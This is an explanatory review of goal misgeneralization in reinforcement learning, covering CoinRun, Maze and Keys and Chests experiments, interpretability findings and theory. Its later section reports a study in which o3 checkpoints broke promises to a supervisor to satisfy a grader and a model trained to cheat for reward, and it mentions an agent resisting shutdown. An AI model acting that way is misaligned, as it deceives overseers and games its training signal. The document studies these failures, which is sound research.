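# Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning and Ensemble Remedies

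## Reinforcement learning, new environments and two ways to fail

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system acts capably in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. Most research on it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. When researchers move the coin, agents that have learned to collect it at the right-hand end of every level often run past it and continue to the end. Because the coin was always at the end during training, the agents earned the same reward whether they were pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

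### How an agent learns from reward

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, which is a number that the designer's reward function assigns. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. One playthrough, from a starting state to an ending one, is an episode. The return is the total reward from a given step onward, and it usually counts later rewards for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, defines it as

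$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. CoinRun researchers usually set $\gamma$ to 0.999. A coin worth 10 points then adds about 9.5 to the return if the agent reaches it in 50 steps and about 6.1 if it takes 500, so a faster route gives a higher return. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

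In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a function with very many adjustable weights. For a video game, the network takes in the pixels of the screen and gives each possible action a probability, and the program draws the next action from those probabilities. Training changes the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. Nobody writes a goal into the network. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues pointed out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that once training ends, the network's actions no longer depend on the reward function used to train it.

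The agents in the main CoinRun experiments learn by an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second output that estimates the return the agent can expect from its current state. This estimate serves as a baseline. Without one, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, there is no way to know whether a reward of 10 is good or bad. The advantage is what the agent got minus what the critic predicted. Training makes an action more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, who analyzed a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), noted that because only the coin earns reward, the critic estimates the probability that the agent will complete the level, discounted for the time it will take.

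Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the most common actor-critic algorithm in this literature. It is designed to keep a single update from changing the policy too much. For each action the agent took, PPO computes the ratio between the action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. It then clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to move further, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues explained in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). For CoinRun the band is usually 0.8 to 1.2, so once a successful action has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further does not improve the objective. Nothing in this procedure refers to a goal, so PPO rates two policies that earn the same return in training as equally good, even if they would behave differently elsewhere.

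### Procgen, CoinRun and the usual test

Researchers long trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, which an agent can master by memorizing them. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they haven't seen. A program generates each level from a random seed, so the supply of new levels is practically endless. The character starts at the far left and the coin sits at the far right. Between them are saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms with lava at the bottom, all of them deadly. An episode ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin, and gets nothing for covering ground, staying alive or reaching the end of the level.

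CoinRun became the first game in Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Two other Procgen games also matter for goal misgeneralization. In Maze, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese, and in Heist, the player needs colored keys to open the locks around a gem. In every game the agent sees a color image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions, some of which may do nothing. The Procgen team also trained policies on blanked-out images to find out what an agent could score without seeing anything. In CoinRun the blind policy averaged about 5 points out of a possible 10, so scoring half the maximum is not evidence that an agent can see the coin or is looking for it.

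To test generalization in Procgen, researchers usually train an agent on a fixed set of levels, by default 500 at the hard setting or 200 at the easy one, and then measure its score on the full range of levels that the generator can produce. The gap between this score and the training score shows how much the agent has memorized. In the original CoinRun study, agents with the better of two network designs were trained on 100 levels and solved 99% of them, but only 67% of new levels. After training on 16,000 levels, they solved 98% of both the training levels and new ones, which shows that with enough variety agents learn skills that carry over to new levels.

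Good performance on unseen levels is a real achievement, but it does not show which goal the agent has learned. The training and test levels come from the same distribution, meaning the same generator produces them with the same probabilities. Layouts and obstacles vary, but the coin is always at the far right. An agent that has learned to get the coin and one that has learned to reach the end of the level will therefore both pass, and testing them on more levels of the same kind will not distinguish them.

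To tell whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, a researcher has to change the distribution of levels. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) did this in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by placing the coin at random. The intended goal, which is what the designer's reward function rewards, is still to get the coin. Reaching the end is a proxy goal, which earned the same reward in training but does not in the new environment. Distinguishing levels are those in which pursuing the proxy goal scores worse on the intended goal, and ordinary CoinRun has practically none. The team trained its agents on 100,000 levels, far more than CoinRun requires for good scores on unseen ones, so memorization is an unlikely explanation for the failure.

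### Lava or the far wall

Two agents might fail in different ways on a CoinRun level that has a lava-filled chasm halfway along and the coin on a low ledge just beyond it. The first mistimes its jump and falls into the lava. This is a capability failure because the agent has stopped acting competently, whatever its goal may be. The second clears the chasm, dodges an enemy, runs past the coin and stays at the far right of the level until time runs out. Its behavior is goal misgeneralization, provided that it consistently runs past the coin and could have taken it.

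An agent that dies or gets stuck scores zero, and so does one that misses the coin and reaches the end of the level. A low average reward on the new levels therefore shows that agents are failing but not how, so researchers have to look at how each episode ended. Koch and colleagues counted the first outcome as a capability failure and the second as a failure of the agent's objective. This count can miss objective failures, because an agent that is only heading right will sometimes hit the coin by accident and receive the full reward.

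How an agent fails depends on the type of change as well as on the agent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues report in the conference slides for the later version of the paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that they induced a capability failure in CoinRun by altering the image contrast. The coin had not moved, but the agent could no longer play properly.

To say that an agent "pursues" the end of the level is to describe its behavior. Koch and colleagues borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, on which a system has a goal if describing it as having that goal helps to predict what it does. The agent need not represent the goal anywhere in its network. This keeps the definition usable, but it also requires some limit, since any behavior at all is optimal for some contrived goal. Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of a bottle cap,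 which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Competence in the new environment, at a task worth naming, is what makes talk of a goal informative. (The 2022 version of the paper replaced the informal test with a probabilistic one.)

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) added the condition that the agent must also be able to achieve the intended goal in the new environment. If reaching the coin required a kind of jump the agent had never learned, running on to the end would count as a capability failure. Shah and colleagues provisionally proposed that a system is capable of a task if it needs only a little further tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch.

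The boundary between the two kinds of failure is still not sharp. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, suggested treating capabilities and alignment as two separate axes of robustness, but conceded that neither had an obvious measure. One commenter on the note pointed out that an observer who wrongly assumes that a planner is competent will infer a goal the planner never had. The same commenter thought that people can usually tell incompetence from a different aim in practice, for example by running further experiments on the system. That seems right for CoinRun, since an agent that crosses every chasm but ignores every coin is not a borderline case.

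### A correct reward and no inner search

Goal misgeneralization resembles an older problem, reward misspecification, in which the reward function itself is wrong. If the designer of CoinRun had awarded points for distance covered, an agent that ran past the coin would have been doing what it was rewarded for. An agent with a misspecified reward scores well despite behaving badly, while an agent that misgeneralizes scores badly on the reward that trained it. Shah and colleagues describe misspecification as a case of incorrect feedback, and goal misgeneralization as a case of correct feedback that fits more than one goal.

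We can only tell the two failures apart if we know what feedback the model received, which is easy in a game but can be hard elsewhere. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences and that gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. The model may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then answered harmful ones the same way. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues did not settle which explanation is right.

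The other related idea is mesa-optimization, Hubinger and colleagues' term for cases in which training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. If that inner objective differs from the training objective, the network may competently pursue the wrong goal in a new environment. Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go for the doors or the red objects.

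The CoinRun result does not depend on internal search. A network could run right and avoid obstacles by reacting to each image, with no plans or stored objective, and still miss the coin. Koch and colleagues state that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization. Conversely, a network that does search internally might be searching for the right thing. Some writers use "mesa-optimization" so broadly that "misaligned mesa-optimizer" and "misgeneralizing agent" mean the same thing, but they are different under the narrower definition.

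### The name, and why the distinction matters

Researchers were discussing the problem informally by 2016, and the red-door example dates from 2019. Evan Hubinger then coined the term "objective robustness" for the property that the CoinRun agents turned out to lack, so the 2021 preprint reported "objective robustness failures". Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who was preparing a paper on the same phenomenon, proposed "goal misgeneralization" instead. Koch and colleagues adopted his term for the version they published at the ICML conference in 2022, partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and partly so that the field would use a single name. Older papers that use the earlier name describe the same failure.

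The reason to treat goal misgeneralization separately is the harm it could do. Koch and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent poses only the risk of accidents, such as a self-driving car failing to brake. An agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach states that are arbitrarily bad by the designer's standard, so greater skill makes it more dangerous. Mikulik gives the example of an agent capable enough to hinder attempts to shut it down. This argument is about possible systems, and it doesn't make accidents minor, since a car that fails to brake can kill people.

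Illustrating the difference requires an environment with negative rewards, which CoinRun lacks. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order and had learned to follow a partner that knew the way. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it from penalty to penalty, although it could observe the negative rewards. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made the outcome worse.

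## Experiments in which trained agents pursue a proxy goal

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning in four experiments published in 2022, using slightly altered versions of three Procgen games. In each experiment, they trained an agent on levels where a proxy goal earned the same reward as the intended goal, or nearly the same. They then changed one feature of the levels and observed the agent without further training. All the agents learned by PPO, normally for 200 million steps, and a training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The networks had no memory, so each action depended only on the current image. Repeating the training from several random seeds gave the same behavior.

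### A direction and a place

In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, the coin was always next to the end wall during training. When they moved it to random spots, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. They call this a directional proxy, because the agent appears to have learned to move right. Going to the wall would have fitted the training levels just as well, but when they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it.

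Shah and colleagues replicated the CoinRun result with V-MPO instead of PPO as the learning algorithm, a network with memory, and a pool of about 100 million training levels instead of 100,000. They trained agents from ten random seeds and tested each for 1,000 episodes. The agents again typically ignored the coin on their way to the end of the level, so the failure can't be explained by PPO, the original network's lack of memory or a shortage of levels.

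In Maze, an agent learned to pursue a location as a proxy for the cheese. The original game puts the cheese at a random spot, but Langosco's team trained the agent on mazes that always had it in the top right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and navigated to the corner. It could not have done this just by preferring one direction, since the way through a maze often doubles back. The agent could still find a route through each new maze, but it went to the wrong destination.

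This result too has been reproduced. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found the same failure in their own grid-world mazes, where the cheese was usually in the top left corner during training.

### A gem or a line

In CoinRun and the first Maze experiment, the proxy for the object was its position. In a second Maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, so the agent could identify it only by its appearance. At test, each maze contained a yellow gem, which matched the original goal's color, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape.

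The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it could reach the gem only by going through the red line. It could still navigate, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner, and it was following color.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. The agent was rewarded in training for reaching a yellow line, which leaves open whether it should prefer a yellow gem or a red line. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. A designer who wanted yellow things would have been satisfied. The experiment is better evidence that an agent can settle firmly on one reading of an ambiguous target, since the agent did not split its choices evenly even though nothing in the reward favored color over shape.

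### Collecting keys for their own sake

The fourth demonstration, Keys and Chests, is adapted from Heist. The agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and using one to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. At test the team reversed the ratio, so half of the keys had no chest to open.

The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chest. This detour takes time, which lowers the discounted return, but it does not by itself make the agent miss a chest. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys that the player is carrying, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those pictures of keys instead of opening the remaining chests.

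Langosco and colleagues describe the keys as an instrumental goal that the agent came to value as an end in itself. They summarize its learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Unlike the corner in Maze, this proxy never matched the reward exactly, even in training, but it offered more frequent successes than opening chests.

An agent that was pursuing chests and already held enough keys would have no reason to look for another key, real or not. Chasing a picture of a key therefore suggests a misgeneralized goal, even if it also involves a perceptual mistake, which one could call a capability failure.

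### Following a bad guide

These four experiments tested agents on levels deliberately altered to separate two goals. The main example in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), an agent that follows its partner from one colored sphere to the next, arose less artificially. It comes from earlier DeepMind research on cultural transmission (learning from others by watching them), and according to the paper, the team had not designed the behavior.

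The correct order for visiting the spheres changes at random from episode to episode. An agent loses reward when it works out the order by trial and error, but in training it often had an expert partner that visited the spheres in the correct order. The partner could vanish partway through the episode, so the agent learned to follow it, remember the order and continue alone. The agent typically got the order right on the first attempt.

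During testing, the researchers kept the partner present for the whole episode and varied how good a guide it was. One version moved at random. Another, the "anti-expert", visited the spheres in the worst possible order, and the agent followed it, scoring far lower than random movement would have. Ideally, the agent would have followed its partner to the first wrong sphere, noticed the penalty and started exploring for itself.

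Following its partner had never lowered the agent's reward in training, where every partner was an expert. The training procedure may also have encouraged following, even though the reward was correct, because the network had to predict its partner's relative position as well as learn from reward. This prediction task does not reward following, as Shah and colleagues point out, but it does encourage the network to track the partner.

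The case also may not meet Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new environment. The agent received the penalty as an input, but it may not have been able to find the correct order without help. If it couldn't, part of its poor score would reflect a missing skill, though its movement toward one wrong sphere after another would still be capable pursuit of something other than the reward.

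### Shields, trees and needless questions

The other examples from Shah and colleagues extend the idea to different kinds of change. In Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples.

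The researchers trained agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on episodes that differed only in lasting 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, these agents kept picking up shields at the expense of apples. The failure was partial, since the agents still ate some apples and their behavior fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were near. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

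In Tree Gridworld, an agent learns continuously, with no resets and no outside changes to the environment, and earns a point for every tree it chops down. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. With one tree left on a map that can hold ten, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 9%, and with none left it is one in a million. At first the agent was so unskilled that chopping faster always earned it more points. As it improved, it felled every tree in most copies of the environment and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the regrowth rate for an empty map to zero, the agent never recovered.

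Shah and colleagues consider this goal misgeneralization because the agent's experience fitted both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" until the trees ran out. The case is less convincing than the one with the partner, because an agent that overharvests and later corrects itself could also be described as one that has not finished learning.

Another example involves no reinforcement learning. The team gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked dialogues. In each, a user asked for the value of an expression with two unknowns, and the model asked for both values before answering. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, however, which has no unknowns, it first replied "What's 6?" The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the variables were known, but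 the dialogues also fit the rule of asking at least one question first.

The simplest case has no neural network either. Shah and colleagues imagine a program that books flights for a user, Alice, by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel that explain her past choices. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The program finds 1, −5 and 2, which would mean that she likes paying more and flying at night. On one of her past choices, the two sets of weights give these scores:

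| Flight | Alice's true weights | The program's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nonstop, at night, cost 7 (her choice) | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, at night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, by day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |

Both put the nonstop flight first, so the program has explained Alice's choice perfectly. Her choices show that she dislikes stops but don't determine the other two weights. On a new set of flights, the program books the one she would like least.

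Together these cases show that goal misgeneralization is possible in many settings, but not how common it is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately designed many of their examples to display it.

### Testing many agents at once

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects with particular colors and shapes. Twelve of the agents learned one target, and the other 96 learned a first target and then a second. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairings, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

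The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even though their training had never involved a choice between two such objects. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for about 90% of the pairings not used to fit the scores.

In their experiments, shape usually influenced the agents more than color did. Langosco's team saw the reverse with the gem and the line, so the preference for color in that experiment is not a general rule. Agents also remained somewhat attracted to the features of their first target after training on a second one, even when the second target lacked those features. An agent's latest reward may therefore be a poor guide to what it will pursue. However, most of these pairings have no right answer. They show what agents choose when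 training hasn't determined which option is correct, so they don't establish that agents abandon an intended goal.

### Language models that search or lie

Two studies from 2026 found related behavior in language models trained with reinforcement learning to write code and operate tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set contained 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 math problems. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The researchers added a cue, such as a tag that looked like a web index label, to every factual question. The cue carried no information about whether a search was necessary.

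They then attached the same tag to math problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model searched the web 40.1% of the time with the tag and 0.9% without it. On the harder DeepMath problems, the figures were 22.6% and 2.7%. The tag had little effect on accuracy on GSM8K, which was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it. A different cue, an instruction about formatting the answer, lowered GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

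The reverse experiment, with cues suggesting code on the math problems, produced little or no needless use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's skill with each tool. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on math, so it had learned to use the search tool well but not Python. In a further test, they put the code cues on the factual questions, which raised needless searching by at most 3.5 percentage points, so the wording of the cue matters as well as the model's skill.

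The model's unnecessary searching most closely resembles Keys and Chests, because the model uses a helpful means where it serves no purpose. The searching is a weaker case of goal misgeneralization, since the model usually still answers correctly and a reward based on answers barely changes. The model learned the wrong rule for when to search, but its final goal may still have been the intended one.

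Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite CoinRun as a precedent for the more worrying proxy goal of satisfying the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. A model with this goal will behave identically to one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To separate the two, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.

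The models were checkpoints (intermediate versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late checkpoint thus tended to do what the grader rewarded in both conditions, including when the grader rewarded honesty but the company's leadership did not favor it.

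Behaviors other than honesty also changed. On 14 coding evaluations, the team gave the grader and another party opposite preferences about neutral matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the models increasingly followed the grader. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were simply more responsive to anything they had read.

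The skills clearly persist in this experiment, and the behavior follows the grader more than the developer, but it is less clear that goal misgeneralization is the cause. The coin in CoinRun was always correctly rewarded, whereas a grader for coding tasks may sometimes give high marks to work that its developers would reject. Højmark and colleagues note that where this happens, training pushes directly against the intended behavior. In a separate test, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat for reward increased its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. If o3's graders also rewarded some cheating, part of its behavior would come from a misspecified reward, but we cannot tell from the results how large that part is.

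## Why training settles on a proxy goal

Suppose one designer trains a CoinRun agent with 10 points for taking the coin, and another gives 10 points for reaching the spot beside the end wall. During training the coin is always at that spot, so both reward functions give the same rewards at the same time on every level. With the same random seed, the two training runs would produce identical networks. If the coin is then placed elsewhere, the designers want different behavior, and one network can't satisfy them both. More training on the same kind of level would not help, because the rewards would still be identical.

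Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every distribution of situations available for training. The goals diverge substantially if, under some other distribution, every optimal policy for the second goal does very badly on the first. If both conditions hold, a training procedure that could return any agent that performs optimally in training might return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

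Their main concern is whether an AI system will report what it knows. In one example, an agent learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" fit the training data equally well. The two goals give different answers when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

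The lemma shows that a wrong goal is possible, but not how likely it is. When agents with different goals score equally well in training, inductive biases and chance determine which one training produces. Inductive biases are the tendencies of a given network and learning algorithm to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

Researchers who try to infer a reward function from behavior face a similar problem. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) noted that several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data. Some of this ambiguity is harmless (for example, doubling every reward does not change which policy is best), but some affects what the agent should do in new situations. When training data leave the solution open in this way, it is called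 underspecification. A proxy goal does not have to match the reward perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues observe that a policy that pursues the proxy is still approximately optimal when levels that distinguish the proxy from the reward are rare.

### Two preconditions, and what favors a proxy

Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. First, the training levels must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new environments. Without such skills, it will fail there without pursuing any goal. Second, there must be a proxy goal that correlates with the reward in training but not in the new environment. The correlation in training is necessary because an agent pursuing something unrelated to the reward would not have scored well.

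Both conditions are easy to meet, since most real tasks require varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But they don't guarantee that an agent will learn a proxy. Training on ordinary CoinRun levels meets both conditions, yet the agents could have learned to go for the coin. The outcome depends mostly on whether the inductive biases favor the proxy.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy goal in two kinds of cases. In the first, the proxy relies on simpler features, or on features that the network learns more easily. For example, an agent can head right without recognizing a coin, which takes up only a few pixels of the screen. In the second, the proxy provides more frequent signals of success than the intended goal does. They suggest this explains the result in Keys and Chests, where the agent came to collect keys it had no use for.

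Picking up a key earns no reward, so a more frequent signal would have to work indirectly, plausibly through the critic. Once the critic has learned that holding a key predicts reward, its estimate of future reward rises whenever the agent picks one up, and training then reinforces the actions that led to the key. Langosco's team did not test this explanation.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" compares the problem to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. It also cites earlier work showing that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward if it is trained to pursue a proxy. Learning a proxy can therefore be a good solution as long as the training conditions last.

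### What the actor and the critic learned in CoinRun

Langosco's team examined a CoinRun agent's critic and actor separately to find out what the agent had learned. They averaged the critic's value estimates over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than at other stages, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The team also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

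Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value reaching the end wall, while the actor had learned to move right. When they tested the agent with a permeable end wall, it ran through the wall every time it got there (n = 114), although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. An actor with the same proxy as the critic would have stopped there or come back.

The actor and critic share the convolutional layers that extract features from the image, and they learned from the same episodes. They still learned different proxies, probably because they have different tasks. The critic estimates how near the reward is, and the wall is a reliable sign of that. The actor only chooses the next move. Every training episode that reached the wall ended there, so the actor never had to learn to stop.

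So correcting the critic might not be enough. Langosco and colleagues warn that the actor could still misgeneralize even if the critic had learned the true value of every state. After training, the agent acts without using the critic.

It is less clear whether the agent's network represents the coin at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a CoinRun agent and then a second network that determined at each step whether an expert should take over. The second network was trained on levels with randomly placed coins. One version took the screen as input and switched to the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. Another version took only the features in the agent's next-to-last layer as input and switched to the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without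 one, mostly near ledges.

Trinh and colleagues infer from indirect evidence that the agent's features do not capture the coin. However, many coins lay on ledges, so calling for help at ledges worked well, and the second network may not have needed information about coins. Earlier layers might also represent the coin, which occasionally stood out in the pixel maps from Langosco's team.

### Color channels and random seeds

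In CoinRun, one of the two goals looks simpler than the other. The difference is less obvious in the experiment where an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose the yellow gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found a flaw in the original test. Shrinking the screen to 64 by 64 pixels had erased the line in about half of the levels they sampled, and the gem in about a fifth. Because the line was so often missing, the agent's preference for the gem is weaker evidence than it seemed. They then built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends, and objects in pure colors that stayed visible. This also cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes.

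One hundred agents trained to reach a yellow line differed only in their random seed, which determines both the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. Each agent was then tested on the same 1,000 levels. On average, a trained agent took 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others chose the gem. Most agents remained good at reaching objects throughout, so the random seed alone had changed which object a capable agent would pursue.

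Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this to the way the network receives images. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and the reward does not favor either channel. An agent that relies on the green channel cannot distinguish a green line from the yellow line it saw in training, and it cannot detect a red line on a black background.

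To check this, they removed the colored background textures and trained 100 new agents. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. The more an agent favored the green line over the red one, the more it tended to favor the yellow gem over the red line. The first preference accounted for a little over half of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). Much of the apparent preference for color over shape was an arbitrary preference for a particular color channel.

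The remaining variation has no clear explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible in only one color channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization here, and they could not explain why about half of these agents pursued a yellow line and the other half a red gem when offered both.

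In their largest test, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in single-channel colors. A researcher who trained only ten agents would very likely have missed both.

The random seed seems to matter much less in CoinRun, where the failure recurred across the seeds that Langosco's and Shah's teams tried. Perhaps heading right is much easier to learn than going for the coin, whereas the red and green channels are about equally useful for finding a yellow line. If so, the seed matters most when the inductive biases are weak.

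### A network that still tracks the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the internals of one of the maze agents that Langosco's team had trained. During training, the cheese appeared on a random square within the 5-by-5 block in the top right corner. Mini's team then tested the agent with the cheese elsewhere and analyzed 5,239 mazes in which it had to choose at some point between the route to the cheese and the route to the corner.

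The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it had not simply adopted the corner as its goal. A statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The agent was less likely to go for cheese that was far from the corner or many steps from where it had to choose. Straight-line distance also seemed to matter when the number of steps was the same, although an ideal agent would consider only the steps. Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several goals that depend on context.

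About halfway through the network, the image has become 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues identified 11 channels whose activity marked the location of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers recorded in another maze. The network's preferred action at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

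The researchers could also steer the agent by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage, which often sent it toward the corresponding part of the maze instead of the cheese. Moving the cheese was more effective than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they did not find. Replacing the numbers had a much smaller effect when averaged over every square of a maze. Action probabilities changed by 1.26% with numbers from a randomly chosen maze and by 0.88% when the other maze had its cheese in the same place.

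This network can therefore represent the cheese's location and still head for the corner. The CoinRun agent may not represent the coin, perhaps because it could finish every training level by reaching the wall that the coin was always beside. The maze agent had to locate the cheese because its position varied within the block. Two other agents, trained with the cheese always on the corner square or within a 2-by-2 block, did not pursue cheese outside the corner region. Their behavior fits this explanation, although the 11 channels come only from the 5-by-5 network.

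### How much simplicity explains

To explain why training settles on a proxy goal by saying that the goal is simpler, we need a measure of simplicity that does not depend on which goal the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues write that moving right "appears to be easier for the agent to learn" than moving to the coin. If the only evidence that moving right is simpler is that the agent learned it, the explanation is circular.

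Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, propose one. Their theory describes an idealized learner that weighs a policy's regret, meaning how far its expected return falls short of the best possible, against its complexity. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner favors the policy with the lowest value of

$$F \approx nG + \lambda \log n$$

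where $n$ is the number of episodes it has learned from, $G$ is the regret and $\lambda$ is the complexity. $\lambda$ is low when many nearby settings of the network's weights give almost the same regret.

Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.1 and a complexity of 5, and a more complex one has no regret and a complexity of 20. The learner favors the simple policy until it has seen about 1,040 episodes, then the complex one. But if the simple policy pursues a perfect proxy, its regret in training is also zero. The policies then differ only in complexity, so the learner favors the simple one however many episodes it sees. This would explain why the CoinRun failure persisted when Shah's team used about 100 million training levels.

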